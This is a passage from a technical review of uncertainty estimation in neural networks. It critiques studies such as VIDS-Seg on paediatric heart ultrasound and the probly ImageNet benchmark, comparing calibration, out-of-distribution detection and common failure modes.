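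In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) studied a more realistic shift. They trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images of adults, then tested them on images of children. Overlap with experts' outlines was above 0.90 (out of 1) for every age group except infants, for whom it was about 0.84 to 0.85 with all three methods tested. The infant images are therefore a good test of whether a model's uncertainty rises with its errors.

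The method freezes a trained network and puts a Gaussian distribution on the weights of its output layer. Unusually, the prior depends on the test image. For an image $x$, the prior density of a set of weights $\theta$ increases with the sum of $\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ over all possible labels $y$. With two labels, this sum is −1.4 if both have a probability of 50%, but −4.6 if one has 99%. The prior therefore favours weights that give the labels similar probabilities. The training labels counteract this for the training images and for others with similar features. They have less effect on an unfamiliar test image, so the posterior should widen. An auxiliary network takes a summary of the training features and the test image's features and outputs the mean and width for each output weight. To prepare this network for shifts, training uses 40 small random subsets of the adult data, which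 differ from the full dataset by chance.

An ordinary Bayesian network's posterior doesn't depend on the input, but the network can still become more uncertain for an unfamiliar one, because the epistemic variance $h^\top S h$ of a Bayesian output layer depends on the input's features. Fischer and Özkan Elsen's argument that it can't is therefore wrong in general. The adaptive prior may still help, but showing this would require comparing it with an ordinary Bayesian output layer on the same frozen network, which the baselines don't include.

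The baselines are an ensemble of ten networks and PHiSeg, which models disagreement among the people who draw the outlines. The measure is the correlation between uncertainty and error across the pixels of an image. The scaled columns show results after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on adults.

| Method | Older children | Older children, scaled | Infants | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
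| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

VIDS-Seg located its errors best in every column. However, temperature scaling alone raised the ensemble to 0.54 for infants, slightly above the unscaled VIDS-Seg. Scaling also narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.13 to 0.08, so reporting only the unscaled results would have considerably overstated the advantage of VIDS-Seg.

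The correlation doesn't measure calibration, because halving every uncertainty value would leave it unchanged. It is also calculated separately for each image, so it doesn't show whether infants' images are more uncertain overall than adults' images. A hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a specialist needs to compare uncertainty between images. An AUROC for separating good outlines from bad ones across all ages would provide that comparison.

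Fischer and Özkan Elsen also report a more practical test, in which they used the outlines to calculate how much blood each infant's heart pumps out per beat and identified weak hearts from the result. The AUROC was 0.94 for VIDS-Seg, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg. These scores measure the quality of the diagnosis, not of the uncertainty estimates. The infant group has 304 outlines with two per examination, so there are at most 152 examinations, and the 0.04 difference between VIDS-Seg and the ensemble could easily be due to chance.

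Other shifts received less attention. When Zhou and colleagues removed one of the four types of MRI scan, the overlap between BMDS-Net's outlines and the experts' fell from 0.90 to 0.39. This would have been an ideal case for testing whether the model's confidence fell too, but they reported calibration only with all four types present.

In the nowcasting study's two example scenes, neither the ensembles nor MOPED consistently handled unfamiliar conditions better. For one storm that formed in a clear sky, the ensembles gave probabilities above 60% and MOPED gave less than 30%. But the ensembles also gave high probabilities in clear areas where no storm formed, while MOPED's were mostly low. Two scenes are too few to tell whether either behaviour is typical.

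### Flagging unknown inputs

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained-weight prior on ImageNet in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of more than 20 methods. All methods start from a published ResNet-50. The mean-field Bayesian network uses the published weights as prior means, with a prior scale of 0.05, and starts with posterior standard deviations of 0.001. Those weights were trained on ImageNet, so the prior uses the same data as the Bayesian stage.

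In the table, selective prediction is the average accuracy as the model declines to answer a growing share of the inputs, starting with those it is least certain about. The last two columns are AUROCs, one for detecting images that resemble ImageNet's classes and one for detecting images that are clearly different.

| Method | Selective prediction | Similar unknown images | Different unknown images |
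|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Bayesian network, pretrained prior means | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational output layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

The pretrained-weight prior gave slightly better selective prediction than the ordinary network but was worse at detecting unknown images similar to the known ones. Temperature scaling was better than the prior at detecting both similar and dissimilar unknown images. None of these results measures calibration, because detection depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the images, and selective prediction depends only on that ranking and the model's accuracy.

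Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by entropy, though not in a two-class problem. For example, with 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives one class 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has a higher entropy than a 60–40 split between two classes. Setting $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, reverses that order.

The Bayesian network's result may depend on how it was trained as much as on its prior. As with MOPED, the posterior starts much narrower than the prior, here by a factor of 50. The KL term therefore starts at about 85 million nats, while learning all the training labels would improve the log-likelihood by only 9 million. Training for 20 epochs may not be enough to widen the posterior to its optimum.

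On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues used a zero-mean prior instead. The Bayesian network then did worse than the ordinary one on all three measures, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.835, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for the ordinary network. This doesn't show that pretrained prior means are better, because the dataset, the architecture and the starting weights changed too.

The benchmark also includes ten Bayesian ImageNet networks with prior scales from 0.01 to 0.15, combined into a set of possible predictions. They reached AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.823, much better than the single Bayesian network. This improvement cannot be credited to the variety of priors alone, because the measure of epistemic uncertainty also changed, to the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the set allows. Applying a similar measure to the ordinary ensemble, without changing its ten networks, raised its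 AUROCs from 0.783 and 0.820 to 0.800 and 0.828. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the uncertainty measure, and part probably comes from averaging ten networks.

The ensemble is a weaker baseline than usual. Its members all start from the same published weights and differ only because fine-tuning is random, so their features are probably more alike than those of separately trained networks. For the same reason, the small variation between the benchmark's three runs understates how much the results depend on the first stage.

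Harrison and colleagues found that the variational output layer detected house numbers better than an ordinary network did, but Hofman and colleagues found it worse on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the original paper's hyperparameters and, on ImageNet, a simpler covariance that ignores correlations between weights. Neither choice fully explains the disagreement, so anyone using this layer should test it on their own unknown inputs.

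Other studies also found that detection and calibration don't always improve together. Jordahn and Olmos found that the variational head greatly improved ECE on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but lowered AUROC. On CIFAR-100, Marković and colleagues' closed-form filter had the best detection but the worst NLL on familiar images. Wilson and colleagues found that the last layer is sufficient, but their evidence for images comes only from ranking measures, so it doesn't show which version is better calibrated.

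### Failures and how they show

| Failure | What the measurements show |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Confidence exceeds accuracy, coverage is too low, and a fitted temperature is above 1 |
| A prior that is too wide | Accuracy exceeds confidence and coverage is too high, though AUROC may be excellent |
| The second stage corrected only the overall level of confidence | The first-stage network with temperature scaling does equally well on every test |
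| The gain came from retraining | An ordinary retrained head has the same NLL and ECE |
| The prior and the posterior used the same data | Coverage on new data is too low and falls further as the prior narrows |
| The Bayesian stage learned too little | Accuracy and resolution are below the first-stage network's, even if reliability is good |
| Training stopped before the posterior widths settled | Uncertainty changes with the starting widths, the optimiser or the number of epochs |
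| Feature collapse | Calibration on familiar data is good, but AUROC on unknown inputs is poor at every prior variance |
| Easy predictions hide bad ones | Overall ECE is low, but ECE is high near edges, in rare classes or in some groups of patients |
| The test data have the wrong base rate | ECE is low on a balanced test set, but probabilities are too high or too low in use |

Mean-field inference can also make a network too uncertain on familiar inputs while a prior fitted to the same data makes it too certain. If the two errors are about equal, they cancel, and ECE and coverage on familiar data look fine. They are unlikely to cancel for inputs in directions that the training data don't cover, because mean-field inference tends to give too little variance there. Low ECE on familiar data with poor calibration under shift is therefore a reason to repeat the tests with a zero-mean prior and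 with a different inference method, changing one at a time.
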